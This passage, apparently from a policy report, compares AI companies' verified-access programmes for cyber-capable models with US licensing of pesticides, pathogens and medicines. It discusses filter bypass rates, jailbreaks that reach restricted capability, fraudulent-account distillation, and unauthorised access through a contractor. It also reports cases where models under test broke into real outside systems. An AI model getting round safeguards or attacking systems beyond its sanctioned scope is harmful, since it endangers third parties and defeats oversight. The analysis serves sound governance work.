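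Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were one model with different safeguards, and Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* describes their successors in the same way. Anthropic therefore does not need to train a separate model for approved users, and can grant or withdraw access by changing a setting. However, anyone who stole the weights of the public model would also have the restricted one.

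### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company later added tiers for people willing to prove they worked in cyber defence. *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders* gives the expansion's size as thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. These figures are too vague to compare with Glasswing's roughly 200 members.

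The programme now has two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. According to OpenAI, Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but still face the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra. Only Red users get fewer refusals from Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. Red organisations can also use a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, but the newer GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval. OpenAI varies access by both user and model, whereas Anthropic's three tiers cover the same models with different safeguards.

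### Who may apply

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set these conditions at the start of December:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks, writing tools and code for them | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Applicants | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
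| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Who decides | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present | None |

If 200 Glasswing members each filled all 25 places, 5,000 people would have the access with the fewest restrictions.

Anthropic can turn down an honest and capable applicant for reasons the applicant can't change. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists several, including the laws of the country where the organisation works and the risk that somebody could force it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI's criteria leave more to the company's judgement. One criterion in its *Trusted Access for Cyber* is "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity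 ecosystem", which probably favours a well-known security company over a small charity defending its own network.

### Proof of identity

An individual who applies to Anthropic must show a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation provides its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying on its behalf must prove their identity. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reports that a contractor, Persona, runs the checks. OpenAI requires individuals to provide a government ID and undergo a know-your-customer check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI does not approve anyone under 18.

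A passport check establishes who opened the account, but somebody else may use it later. OpenAI therefore requires individual Daybreak users to sign in with a hardware security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy off it. A criminal who steals the user's password can't get in without another of the user's sign-in methods. But a user can still hand the key to a friend.

### Purpose and competence

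Applicants for Defense Access describe their security work and how they will use the model. They also declare that they meet certain security standards, such as requiring more than a password to log in. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, so it presumably doesn't investigate most of these statements in depth.

Red Team Access requires evidence. A company with its own testing team must supply all of the following:

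- proof that it has a security programme, such as a certificate under the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 or a bug bounty scheme that has paid outsiders for reporting flaws for at least a year;
- the team's name, leader and approximate size;
- confirmation that somebody with authority over each system approves every test in advance;
- evidence of skill, such as a professional certificate in penetration testing, published research or an edited test report.

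A specialist testing firm can instead show one strong credential, such as recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A small firm without such a credential needs at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration, public information about its services and proof of recent work. Anthropic prefers documents that it can check with the issuer, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

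For Specialized Access, the organisation must also prove that it has authority to test critical systems and explain what work it can't do with Red Team Access. Requiring that explanation is useful for any licence, because applicants must justify the extra danger instead of requesting the highest tier by default.

In a published form, OpenAI asks organisations to identify themselves and a main contact, describe their relationship with OpenAI and explain how they will use the programme. Under the form's terms, the answers become part of a contract with OpenAI, so anyone who lies breaches it. A law on public licences could make the same lie a crime.

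### Scope and technical enforcement

Anthropic's basic permission covers an organisation's work on its own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate approval for each service, and its staff must review the results before the client sees them. OpenAI's June rules were stricter and banned any use for outside customers. At every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference and attacks that cause physical damage. Its cyber permissions do not loosen the safeguards on biology, for which it has a separate verification programme.

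Filters enforce some of these limits. Anthropic tested them on Opus 5.5 with CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. The model made 50 attempts under each tier's settings, five at each of ten challenges. For users without approval, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68%. ETV Bharat notes that this is practically the same as its 67.6% success rate with no safeguards.

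At the Defense tier, filters and logs can support each other. If every attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, a dishonest user would on average be blocked 11 or 12 times before succeeding, which should give Anthropic time to notice. At the Red Team tier, the filters made no measurable difference on this test. They still block certain actions, such as deploying ransomware, but Anthropic otherwise depends on choosing its users well and monitoring them afterwards.

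Ansari surveyed 20 ways of governing models in use, including monitoring and enforcement, and found that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. But he thinks they work only against users of low or medium skill, and only if the company running the model cooperates. A government that made developers enforce user licences would therefore have to inspect the developers as well.

### Logging

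Both companies can monitor what approved users do. Anthropic normally requires users to let it keep their data, and its staff review cases that its automated systems flag. Organisations that already had permission to use Fable or Mythos without data retention are exempt when they use the cyber programme for internal work. The exemption protects confidential information, but if a client's network were hacked a month later, Anthropic could not review the conversations. The company plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, which would protect confidentiality and still allow investigations if investigators could get the records.

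### Renewal, revocation and appeal

Anthropic's published rules give no expiry date for an approval, but the company raises its requirements over time. Defense users may currently connect their software to the model with API keys (secret codes) that expire within seven days. From 15 December 2026 they may not use API keys at all. OpenAI withdraws an individual's approval if they turn off the required account security. They must then fix the problem, prove their identity again and reapply, and OpenAI does not guarantee that it will approve them.

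Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days, but the rules mention no appeal to anyone outside the company. At OpenAI, support staff cannot override a failed identity check or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI once removed some Blue users' access because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. A public licensing body would normally have to restore a licence it had removed by mistake.

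### Two proposals for public rules

The proposed "AI driver's licence" would require people to pass a course and an exam before using advanced AI systems. An international body such as ISO, which writes technical standards, would set the requirements. Independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would check those organisations and the companies supplying the models. A company that served an unlicensed user would face a penalty. The course would take five to 12 hours, and a single licence would cover every advanced system. The plan leaves out background checks because they would make the licence slower to get, more expensive and less popular.

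The proposal suits dangerous models poorly, mainly because it uses the EU AI Act's high-risk category to decide which systems need a licence. A manager who sorts job applications with AI would need one, while somebody asking a general chatbot to write malware might not. A list of dangerous abilities could replace the category, but the ethics exam would remain a problem. The proposal is meant to reduce malicious use as well as misuse by organisations, and a criminal can pass the exam as easily as anyone else.

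Toh and Jain's three-tier scheme classifies AI systems rather than users. Tier 1, for learning, consists of deliberately limited models that anybody can use anonymously or download. Tier 2, for research and business, contains more capable models, whose users must register and identify themselves. Tier 3 contains models at or near the frontier, which only vetted organisations can use, through structured access with full logs.

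A system gets a tier from 1 to 3 on each of four scales: its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in the field where people use it (D), and its declared use and safety record (S). The highest result decides:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

An agent that has only moderate ability but can work for hours with authority to act on its user's behalf might score 2 for capability and 3 for autonomy. It would go into Tier 3 because the highest score determines the tier. This rule prevents a developer from offsetting a serious danger with low scores elsewhere.

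But Fable and Mythos have the same weights, which were at the frontier when Anthropic released them, so under the rule both would score 3 for capability and the public would lose Fable, whatever its safeguards. Anthropic could argue that the safeguards are part of the system and lower its capability score, but then the tier would depend on how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about in June. The S scale also combines the danger of a use with a safety record, although a more dangerous use should narrow access and a better record should widen it.

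Toh and Jain's three-tier model improves on the companies' programmes by having independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, define the tiers and oversee access to them. But it doesn't specify what an organisation would have to show to qualify for Tier 3. Anthropic's list of certificates and documents is much more useful for that, and a regulator could adopt something like it.

### A hospital applies

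Suppose a regional hospital with a six-person security team finds malicious software on its network. It wants a model to work out what the software does and whether it got in through a flaw in the patient-records system. In May, health systems were already hoping to join Glasswing, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic allows Mythos users to share cyber threats*. Hospitals of this kind have been eligible for Defense Access since October. NEX Panamá's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, a Spanish version of Anthropic's announcement, specifically mentions regional hospitals.

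The hospital's administrator submits one application for the whole organisation, proves their own identity and describes the team's work. They confirm that staff need more than a password to log in and that the hospital replaces its API keys every seven days. Anthropic aims to give the team access two days later.

The administrator then has to choose who can use it. On Anthropic's Team plan, the permission applies to every user, so doctors who use the same plan to draft letters would also get a model with fewer safeguards against hacking. On an Enterprise plan, the administrator can limit the permission to the six people who need it. The team should remove patients' details from records of network activity before uploading them, because Anthropic will normally keep the data.

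The team can now analyse the malware and confirm the flaw. To simulate a full attack on the hospital, it needs Red Team Access, which requires evidence of authorised testing and skilled testers. A hospital that hires outside testers can't apply on their behalf. The testing firm must get its own approval, then a further one to work for clients. Some medical equipment may also be off limits, because even Red Team users can't test high-risk safety systems. Anthropic's examples include aircraft and power grids, so the team would have to ask whether a drug pump counts.

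No equivalent public licence exists, but a national cyber-security agency could run one along the following lines:

| | Anthropic's Defense Access | A possible public licence |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The hospital | The hospital, naming the six users |
| Evidence | Identity, description of work, security declaration | The same, plus a background check and a short exam for each user |
| Decision | Two days, by Anthropic | 20 working days, by the agency, with a temporary licence in an emergency |
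| Models covered | Anthropic's | Restricted models from every developer |
| Duration | No stated limit | Two years |
| Refusal or revocation | New application after seven days | Written reasons and an appeal to a tribunal |

If the exam followed a course as long as the one in the driver's licence proposal, the six staff would spend a total of 30 to 72 hours on it. In exchange, they would not have to apply to Anthropic and OpenAI separately, and neither company could cut them off without a reason that a tribunal would accept. The emergency licence is essential because criminals who have broken into a hospital's systems could do serious damage in 20 working days.

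A mistaken approval would also do more harm under the public licence. If Anthropic approves a fraudster, OpenAI may still turn them away, but a fraudster approved by the agency would have access to every restricted model. Developers should therefore keep the right to suspend a licensed user whose behaviour looks dangerous, provided they report the suspension to the agency within a day or so and the agency decides whether it should continue.

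### People or organisations

Licensing organisations takes less work than licensing individuals, because one decision can cover dozens of users. An organisation also has an address, assets that a court can seize and a reputation to lose. However, the developer may never meet the people who use the model. Anthropic requires Red Team organisations to declare that they carry out background checks, but a careless employer could still let an untrustworthy tester through.

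Licensing individuals makes each person responsible for what they do with the model, and they could keep the licence when they change jobs. It is also the only route for independent researchers, who report many software flaws but may have no employer to vouch for them. Anthropic limits individuals to Defense Access. This is understandable, because one person is easier to bribe or impersonate than a testing team, but it excludes some skilled researchers from work they could do responsibly.

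A licence for the most dangerous abilities should cover both the organisation that answers for the work and the named people who do it. Anthropic comes close to this in its upper two tiers, where an organisation can add only members of the team named in its application. If the organisation exceeds its user limit, all of its workspaces lose access until it removes the extra users. Anthropic's public rules describe no way of warning OpenAI when Anthropic removes one of these people for misconduct. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how much influence the two companies have gained by choosing which defenders get the best tools. A shared blacklist would add to that influence, so an independent body should run it and hear complaints from the people on it.

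### Competence or trustworthiness

A driving test mostly measures competence, because most drivers who hurt people do so by accident. Harm from hacking is usually deliberate, and a certificate in penetration testing proves only that somebody can break into a computer, a skill that both hospitals and criminal gangs can use. An exam therefore cannot be the main safeguard against deliberate misuse.

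Trustworthiness is much harder to test. A criminal-record check finds only people the police have caught, and a reference may come from a friend. A history of reporting flaws to software makers is better evidence, since the person could have sold or exploited the flaws instead. Anthropic accepts such a history from individual researchers. But such a history takes time to build, so newcomers would need another route, perhaps supervised work at an organisation that already has a licence.

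Competence still matters when the model acts on its own. The people who ran AISI's hacking exercise were experts with no wish to harm anyone, yet some of their agents attacked real targets. Nobody had clearly told the agents what was off limits. A useful exam would test whether applicants can set those limits, cut an agent off from the wider internet and stop it quickly. A certificate in penetration testing may not cover these skills.

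## Precedents for licensing people: pesticides, pathogens and medicines

The United States already licenses people to handle some useful but dangerous products. Farmers take an exam or a course before they spray certain pesticides, scientists pass an FBI check before they work with anthrax, and patients register before a pharmacist will give them one acne drug. The newest of these systems dates from 2006, so all have run long enough to show some results.

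### Restricted-use pesticides

Anyone can buy a general-use pesticide, such as a garden insect spray. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classifies a product as restricted-use if it could unreasonably harm people or the environment even when users follow an ordinary label. The classification applies to the product rather than the chemical, so a company can sell a dilute version of a chemical to the public and a concentrated one to certified users, much as Anthropic supplies one model as both Fable and Mythos.

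The law binds sellers as well as users. The federal regulation, in the copy published by CustomsMobile, makes it unlawful to use a restricted pesticide or "make available for use" such a pesticide, except as the rules allow. Dealers must check the buyer's certificate and record the sale. Most states run their own certification schemes under EPA-approved plans. Where no approved plan exists, EPA can run the scheme itself. eCFR's *§ 171.311 EPA-administered applicator certification programs* extends the certification requirement to anyone who supervises the use of a restricted pesticide.

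Commercial applicators, such as pest-control workers, must pass written exams on safe handling and on the kind of work they do. Fumigating a building requires a different qualification from spraying crops. In some states, farmers who treat their own land can take a training course instead. A certificate lasts at most five years, and the holder renews it with another exam or further training.

An uncertified worker may also spray many restricted pesticides under a certified applicator's supervision. EPA's *Pesticides; Certification of Pesticide Applicators* (2017) updated rules that dated from 1974, partly to give these workers better safety training. The supervisor must be reachable but often need not be present. One certificate can therefore cover a whole crew, which saves money but lets people who have not been tested handle the chemical. EPA no longer lets uncertified workers spray paraquat,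 a weedkiller that can kill someone who swallows a small amount, even under supervision.

It is hard to tell how often certified applicators break the rules, because each state enforces them separately and relies heavily on complaints. The weedkiller dicamba gives some idea of what certification can achieve. After dicamba drifted onto neighbouring farms and damaged crops, EPA restricted new versions of it to trained applicators. The agency still received about 3,500 reports of damage in 2021, some of which may have been mistaken. Better training could solve only part of the problem, because dicamba can evaporate from a field even after a farmer has sprayed it correctly.

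An exam suits pesticides fairly well because much of the harm comes from ignorance or carelessness, but it does not stop someone who wants to poison a neighbour's well.

### How the United States controls dangerous pathogens

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with training in microbiology and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to researchers. The supplier dealt only with established laboratories, so Harris faxed an application on forged letterhead and gave his home as the laboratory's address. The supplier approved the account and sent the vials. According to Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, the supplier's staff became suspicious only when Harris phoned to complain about the delay and described his planned experiments. Police found the vials unopened in his car. No law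 prohibited him from acquiring plague, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

Under a law Congress passed in 1996, any laboratory that sent or received a listed pathogen had to register with the CDC from 1997, but laboratories that already had one and never shipped it were exempt. When someone posted anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001, the FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the bacterium, and the CDC's list was probably incomplete. Two further laws, in 2001 and 2002, extended the rules to possession and barred certain people from access. A licence for AI users would have the same gap if it covered only new customers and not organisations that already had the model.

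The Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC runs with the Department of Agriculture, now controls pathogens and toxins such as anthrax, Ebola and ricin in several stages:

1. An organisation registers by giving details of its building, the agents it wants, the work it plans and everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate.
2. The FBI checks each person's records. An approval lasts three years.
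3. The organisation asks permission before it transfers or imports an agent, and may send one only to another registered organisation.
4. A few experiments need separate approval, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors might need to treat it. In 2024 the programme received two requests of this kind and approved both.
5. Inspectors return, sometimes unannounced, and the organisation normally renews its registration every three years.

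At the end of 2024 the programme had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 approved people. During the year it granted 4,210 approvals, and the FBI identified 18 people whom the law barred. Seven of them were in the country unlawfully and six had serious criminal convictions. Four people appealed unsuccessfully.

Fewer than one person in 200 failed the check. The rules may deter unsuitable people from applying, and laboratories presumably screen their own staff first. But the FBI only searches records for eight disqualifying conditions, including illegal drug use and a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces.

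Inventories have a different weakness, which is that they can miss theft by copying. Laboratories reported nine losses and no thefts in 2024. They recovered one of the missing items, and the other eight cases were record-keeping problems, such as staff using or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. But a thief could take a trace of bacteria and grow more elsewhere, and the inventory would still match the vials in the laboratory. An inventory would also miss somebody copying a model's weights.

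The programme reports that since 2003, work with these agents in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no illness among the public. That is a good safety record, although nobody knows how many accidents or attacks would have happened without the rules. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes a gap in the programme, which covers whole genomes but not shorter sequences of concern.

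### The anthrax letters of 2001

The anthrax letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins mailed them, acting alone. Ivins worked at the US Army's infectious-disease laboratory in Maryland, where he had made and maintained a batch of spores called RMR-1029. By 2007, genetic tests had led investigators to that batch. They then investigated everyone who had had access to it, and found that Ivins had worked suspicious hours in the laboratory just before each mailing.

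Ivins died by suicide in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no jury heard the evidence. Investigators had earlier suspected another scientist, Steven Hatfill, but cleared him because he never had access to the rooms that held RMR-1029. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from. The panel did not review the laboratory hours or Ivins's emails, so its finding weakens the case against him but does not clear him. The FBI and the Justice Department published a reply, which is included in the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Documents*.

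If the department is right, the attacker was among the people the government trusted most with anthrax. The FBI's checks began only after the attacks, and they might not have stopped him even if they had existed earlier. The department's summary describes emails in which Ivins struggled with his mental health, but the law bars people on mental health grounds only if an authority has formally judged them mentally unfit or committed them to an institution. Since 2012, laboratories with the most dangerous agents have also had to assess whether staff are suitable and keep watching for problems. This is sensible because colleagues may notice a change long before the next check, which happens every three years.

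### What the pathogen rules cost researchers

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, measured how American research changed after the laws of 2001 and 2002. They counted scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola, leaving out reviews of earlier work, and compared the number with the amount of research funding. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules did not restrict. Morse gives the results:

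| Organism | Papers per $1 million before | Papers per $1 million after | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (unrestricted) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

The cost of a *Klebsiella* paper also rose, so the new rules can't explain the whole increase. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* figure leaves a 3.7-fold rise for anthrax and a 1.5-fold rise for Ebola. Even these figures may overstate the effect of the rules, because funding for research on potential weapons rose sharply after 2001, and money spent on new buildings and vaccine trials produces few papers, at least at first.

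Scientists who worked under the rules had no doubt that compliance was expensive. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that laboratories had diverted research money to cameras, guards and walls. They had to record precise volumes even when moving samples between containers in the same room. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army laboratory, said she waited about a month in 1998 for clearance to enter its highest-security area. By 2010, a newcomer needed six to nine months just to start training in a less secure area.

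Long waits also affect new organisations. Of the seven laboratories that the Select Agent Program approved in 2024, one had applied in 2019.

Some of the harm that critics predicted didn't happen. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports that there was no mass exodus of American scientists, and that a few "gatekeeper" institutions did not come to dominate. Dias and colleagues found that more people published on anthrax and Ebola after 2002 than before, though authors also left the field faster. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew in Ebola research but shrank in anthrax studies that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. These were the safest studies, so the rules may have discouraged work they were never meant to restrict.

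The system has since shrunk from over 400 registered facilities and more than 13,000 individuals at the end of 2012, by Morse's count, to 230 organisations and 8,902 people in 2024. With fewer holders, there are fewer places from which a pathogen can escape, but some useful research may also have stopped.

### A registration scheme for an acne drug

Isotretinoin treats severe acne but can cause serious birth defects if a woman takes it during pregnancy. Since 2006 Americans have been able to get it only through a programme called iPLEDGE. According to *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment*, every distributor, pharmacy, prescriber and patient has to enrol. Patients who could become pregnant must also do the following:

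- take a pregnancy test before treatment and another every month during it;
- use two forms of contraception at once, or declare that they are abstaining from sex, from 30 days before treatment until 30 days after;
- confirm every month, through the iPLEDGE system, that they are following the rules.

This programme is much stricter than a pesticide certificate because it licenses the final user and checks her again every month. It replaced an earlier programme, SMART, under which doctors often skipped the checks. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* reports that over a third of women under SMART did not get the two pregnancy tests they were supposed to have before treatment.

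Even so, women taking isotretinoin reported more than 4,600 pregnancies between 2006 and 2017. The pregnancy rate peaked at 0.65% in the first year of iPLEDGE and settled between 0.3% and 0.5%. The fall might mean the programme improved with practice, but it does not show how iPLEDGE compares with SMART.

Published reviews disagree on that comparison. *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* describes a study of 9,912 courses of treatment among patients of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health provider, from 2004 to 2008. The study found 29 exposed pregnancies, or 2.9 per 1,000 courses. The review says the risk fell significantly under iPLEDGE, but the paper on European compliance says comparative data suggest no significant reduction.

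A study with only 29 pregnancies could detect only a large effect. If each programme had covered half the courses, the pregnancies would have had to split about 21 to 8, a fall of more than 60%, for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The study could easily have missed a smaller but worthwhile improvement.

Comparisons between countries don't show a large benefit either. *Use of isotretinoin among girls and women of childbearing age* gives 3.3 to 6.5 exposed pregnancies per 1,000 users in the United States, 3.5 to 6.7 in Germany and 3.1 to 6.2 in Canada. French studies found fewer than one. Canada's programme has much the same precautions as iPLEDGE but is voluntary, according to *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability*. The American figures come from reports to the drug regulator, while the Canadian ones come from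 health-service data. Unreported pregnancies are missing from the American figures, so the true American rate may be higher.

The causes of the pregnancies help explain this disappointing result. Under SMART, an estimated 13% of exposed pregnancies had already begun when treatment started, and a compulsory test could prevent most of those exposures. The rest began later, for reasons such as failed contraception or unsuccessful abstinence. A monthly test can detect a pregnancy sooner, but by then the woman has already been taking the drug. Similarly, checking AI users at sign-up can't control what they do afterwards.

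The programme also deters some people. Isotretinoin prescriptions declined after iPLEDGE began. Use of contraceptives alongside the drug rose slightly at first, but the increase did not last. Fewer prescriptions mean fewer pregnancies exposed to the drug, but more people with untreated acne. *Signal mining and analysis of adverse events associated with Isotretinoin* notes that iPLEDGE is widely considered one of the strictest such programmes and involves more administration than others. When iPLEDGE moved to a new website in December 2021, many patients could not get their medicine because they, their doctors or their pharmacists could not log in.

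### Opioids and dishonest licence holders

Doctors who prescribe opioid painkillers in the United States must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), as must the pharmacies and distributors that supply the pills. A prescription is lawful only if the doctor issues it for a legitimate medical purpose. Yet during the 2000s some clinics, known as pill mills, sold prescriptions to almost anyone who could pay. Some patients with legitimate prescriptions also sold their pills or gave them away.

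Medical training did not prevent pill mills, since the doctors who ran them knew how opioids work. Their licences made the business possible, because pharmacists normally accept a registered doctor's prescription. Proving that a doctor acted dishonestly is also difficult. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022) the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the doctor knew or intended that the prescriptions were unauthorised. This protects doctors who make honest mistakes, but it also gives dishonest ones a defence. A certified hacker could similarly claim to have believed that a network's owner had agreed to a test.

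The authorities had the data, because distributors had to report their opioid shipments to the DEA. In 2016 the *Charleston Gazette-Mail* revealed that distributors had sent nearly nine million hydrocodone pills in two years to a single pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. The pharmacy had customers from elsewhere, but a total of more than 20,000 pills per resident was a reason to investigate.

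### How the systems compare

| | Restricted pesticides | Select agents | Isotretinoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence holders | Roughly a million applicators | 8,902 people at 230 organisations | Every patient, prescriber, pharmacy and distributor |
| Main check | Knowledge | Criminal and other records | Pregnancy tests and a monthly declaration |
| Tracing the product | Sales records; little control after purchase | Inventories and approved transfers | Each monthly supply, but not each pill |
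| Burden | An exam or course, then renewal | Months of waiting, security costs and detailed records | Monthly tests and paperwork |
| Typical failure | Damage despite correct use, or careless use | A trusted insider | Behaviour between checks |

The pesticide system is the closest match to an AI model sold only to certified users, because it covers a commercial product and a large number of buyers. But its main check is unsuited to a model that criminals want. The Select Agent Program takes more account of deliberate misuse, but it relies on regular inspections, which a government can carry out at 230 laboratories but could not carry out as closely for a million users. A licence to use hacking models would therefore need some of the Select Agent Program's checks for the most dangerous tier and something closer to a pesticide certificate for the rest.

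### When every use leaves a record

A pesticide dealer knows who bought weedkiller but not where the buyer sprayed it. The company that runs a hosted AI model can log every request and answer. It can also cut a user off within minutes, whereas a farmer who loses a certificate may still have weedkiller in storage.

Logging would make supervised use much safer. A certified tester could let a trainee use a restricted model, then review everything the trainee had asked it to do. The model could also require a second certified person's approval before certain actions, such as attacking a new computer. The Select Agent Program similarly requires approval for particular experiments, but it has to trust the laboratory not to run them secretly.

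Logs would help less against someone like Ivins, as the Justice Department describes him. He had legitimate reasons to grow anthrax, and a dishonest security tester's requests could likewise look just like an honest one's. A user can also save an attack program the model writes and sell it, and the log will show only who asked for it.

Someone also has to read the logs, and the Kermit case shows that this doesn't always happen. If 5,000 certified users each made 200 requests a day and a filter flagged one request in 1,000, the company would have 1,000 requests to review each day. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each can finish 48 in an eight-hour day, so the company would need about 21 reviewers. With a million users, as many as the pesticide system has, it would need more than 4,000.

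The logs would also let a government test whether the licence worked. Researchers have argued about iPLEDGE for years, partly because it started everywhere at once, leaving no comparison group. A regulator could introduce a new requirement, such as an exam, for a randomly chosen half of licensed organisations six months before the others. If the two groups then attempted prohibited attacks equally often, the regulator could drop the exam and spend the money on reviewers.

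## How access for certified users fails, and what it costs

A check on users fails if an applicant lies about who they are. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models. The accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic closed.

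Anthropic, which made the accusation, competes with the three companies and supports export controls on China. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported at the time that none of the three had responded publicly. But Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and according to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had also got around OpenAI's restrictions.

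These accounts used Anthropic's ordinary service, and Anthropic probably checked them less thoroughly than it now checks applicants to its programme for security professionals. Still, Anthropic responded in part by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters exploited those routes most. Security researchers are also the people most likely to need a licence for a hacking model.

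Copying a model takes a huge number of prompts, which helped Anthropic notice the copying. The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, but thousands of them sent similar prompts. Someone who wants help with a single attack may need only one account, and would leave no such pattern.

### Shared access and weak suppliers

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it in April 2026. The report came two weeks after the announcement and relied on documents and an unnamed source. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly found the model with the help of information that hackers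 had stolen from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. The Next Web reported that the company had no evidence that the access had spread beyond those systems. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, so the details still depend on Bloomberg's reporting.

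If the report is right, the group used the access of somebody who already had a legitimate connection to the company, so none of them had to forge a passport or pass a skills test. A licensing scheme that vets customers but not contractors would have the same gap.

David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the first 40 or so companies, and that each new member made a leak more likely. He also thought China must already have got in, but that is a guess. An amateur group's success makes it more plausible but is not evidence that it happened.

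### Insiders and public versions

A vetted user can also become malicious, as the Justice Department believes an Army scientist did in the anthrax attacks of 2001. Another identity check would not catch such a person, because they are who they claim to be.

Approved organisations can do harm without meaning to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. One outside partner had built all four tests. According to the instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but the partner's set-up had connected them to the internet by mistake.

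Certification also achieves little if the public version's safeguards fail. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model underneath, so anyone with a good enough jailbreak for Fable 5 would not have needed permission to use Mythos 5. Fine-tuning can have a similar effect if a company offers it to the public. A company with a restricted model therefore has to secure its public service as carefully as its list of approved users.

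### How the risk grows with the number of users

Suppose each certified user has a 1-in-10,000 chance of seriously misusing the system in a year, and users behave independently. The chance of at least one case among *n* users is then 1 − 0.9999^*n*. That is about 1% for 100 users and about 63% for 10,000, even though each user is equally trustworthy in both cases.

Monitoring lowers these figures if it stops some attempts before they do harm:

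| Certified users | No monitoring | Monitoring stops half of attempts | Monitoring stops 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 22% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 39% | 9.5% |

The middle row is the number of people who would have Anthropic's least restricted access if every Glasswing member filled all its places. The 1-in-10,000 rate is invented, and nobody has enough experience of these programmes to estimate the real one. But the table shows why a regulator might accept 10,000 users for a model that could cause a costly data breach and only 100 for one that could help someone start a pandemic. If a million members of the public had access instead, the same rate would produce about 100 cases a year.

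The users' risks are unlikely to be independent, because many users share an employer, a contractor or a login system. Suppose the 10,000 users work in 100 organisations of 100 people each, and a failure at one organisation exposes all its accounts to misuse. If each organisation has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing in a year, the chance of any misuse that year falls to about 1%, but one failure would expose 100 accounts. The average is still one misused account a year. A regulator could see no misuse for decades and wrongly conclude that the scheme was safe. Anthropic's four incidents shared a cause in this way, as did the thousands of false accounts under one reseller.

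### What monitoring and revocation change

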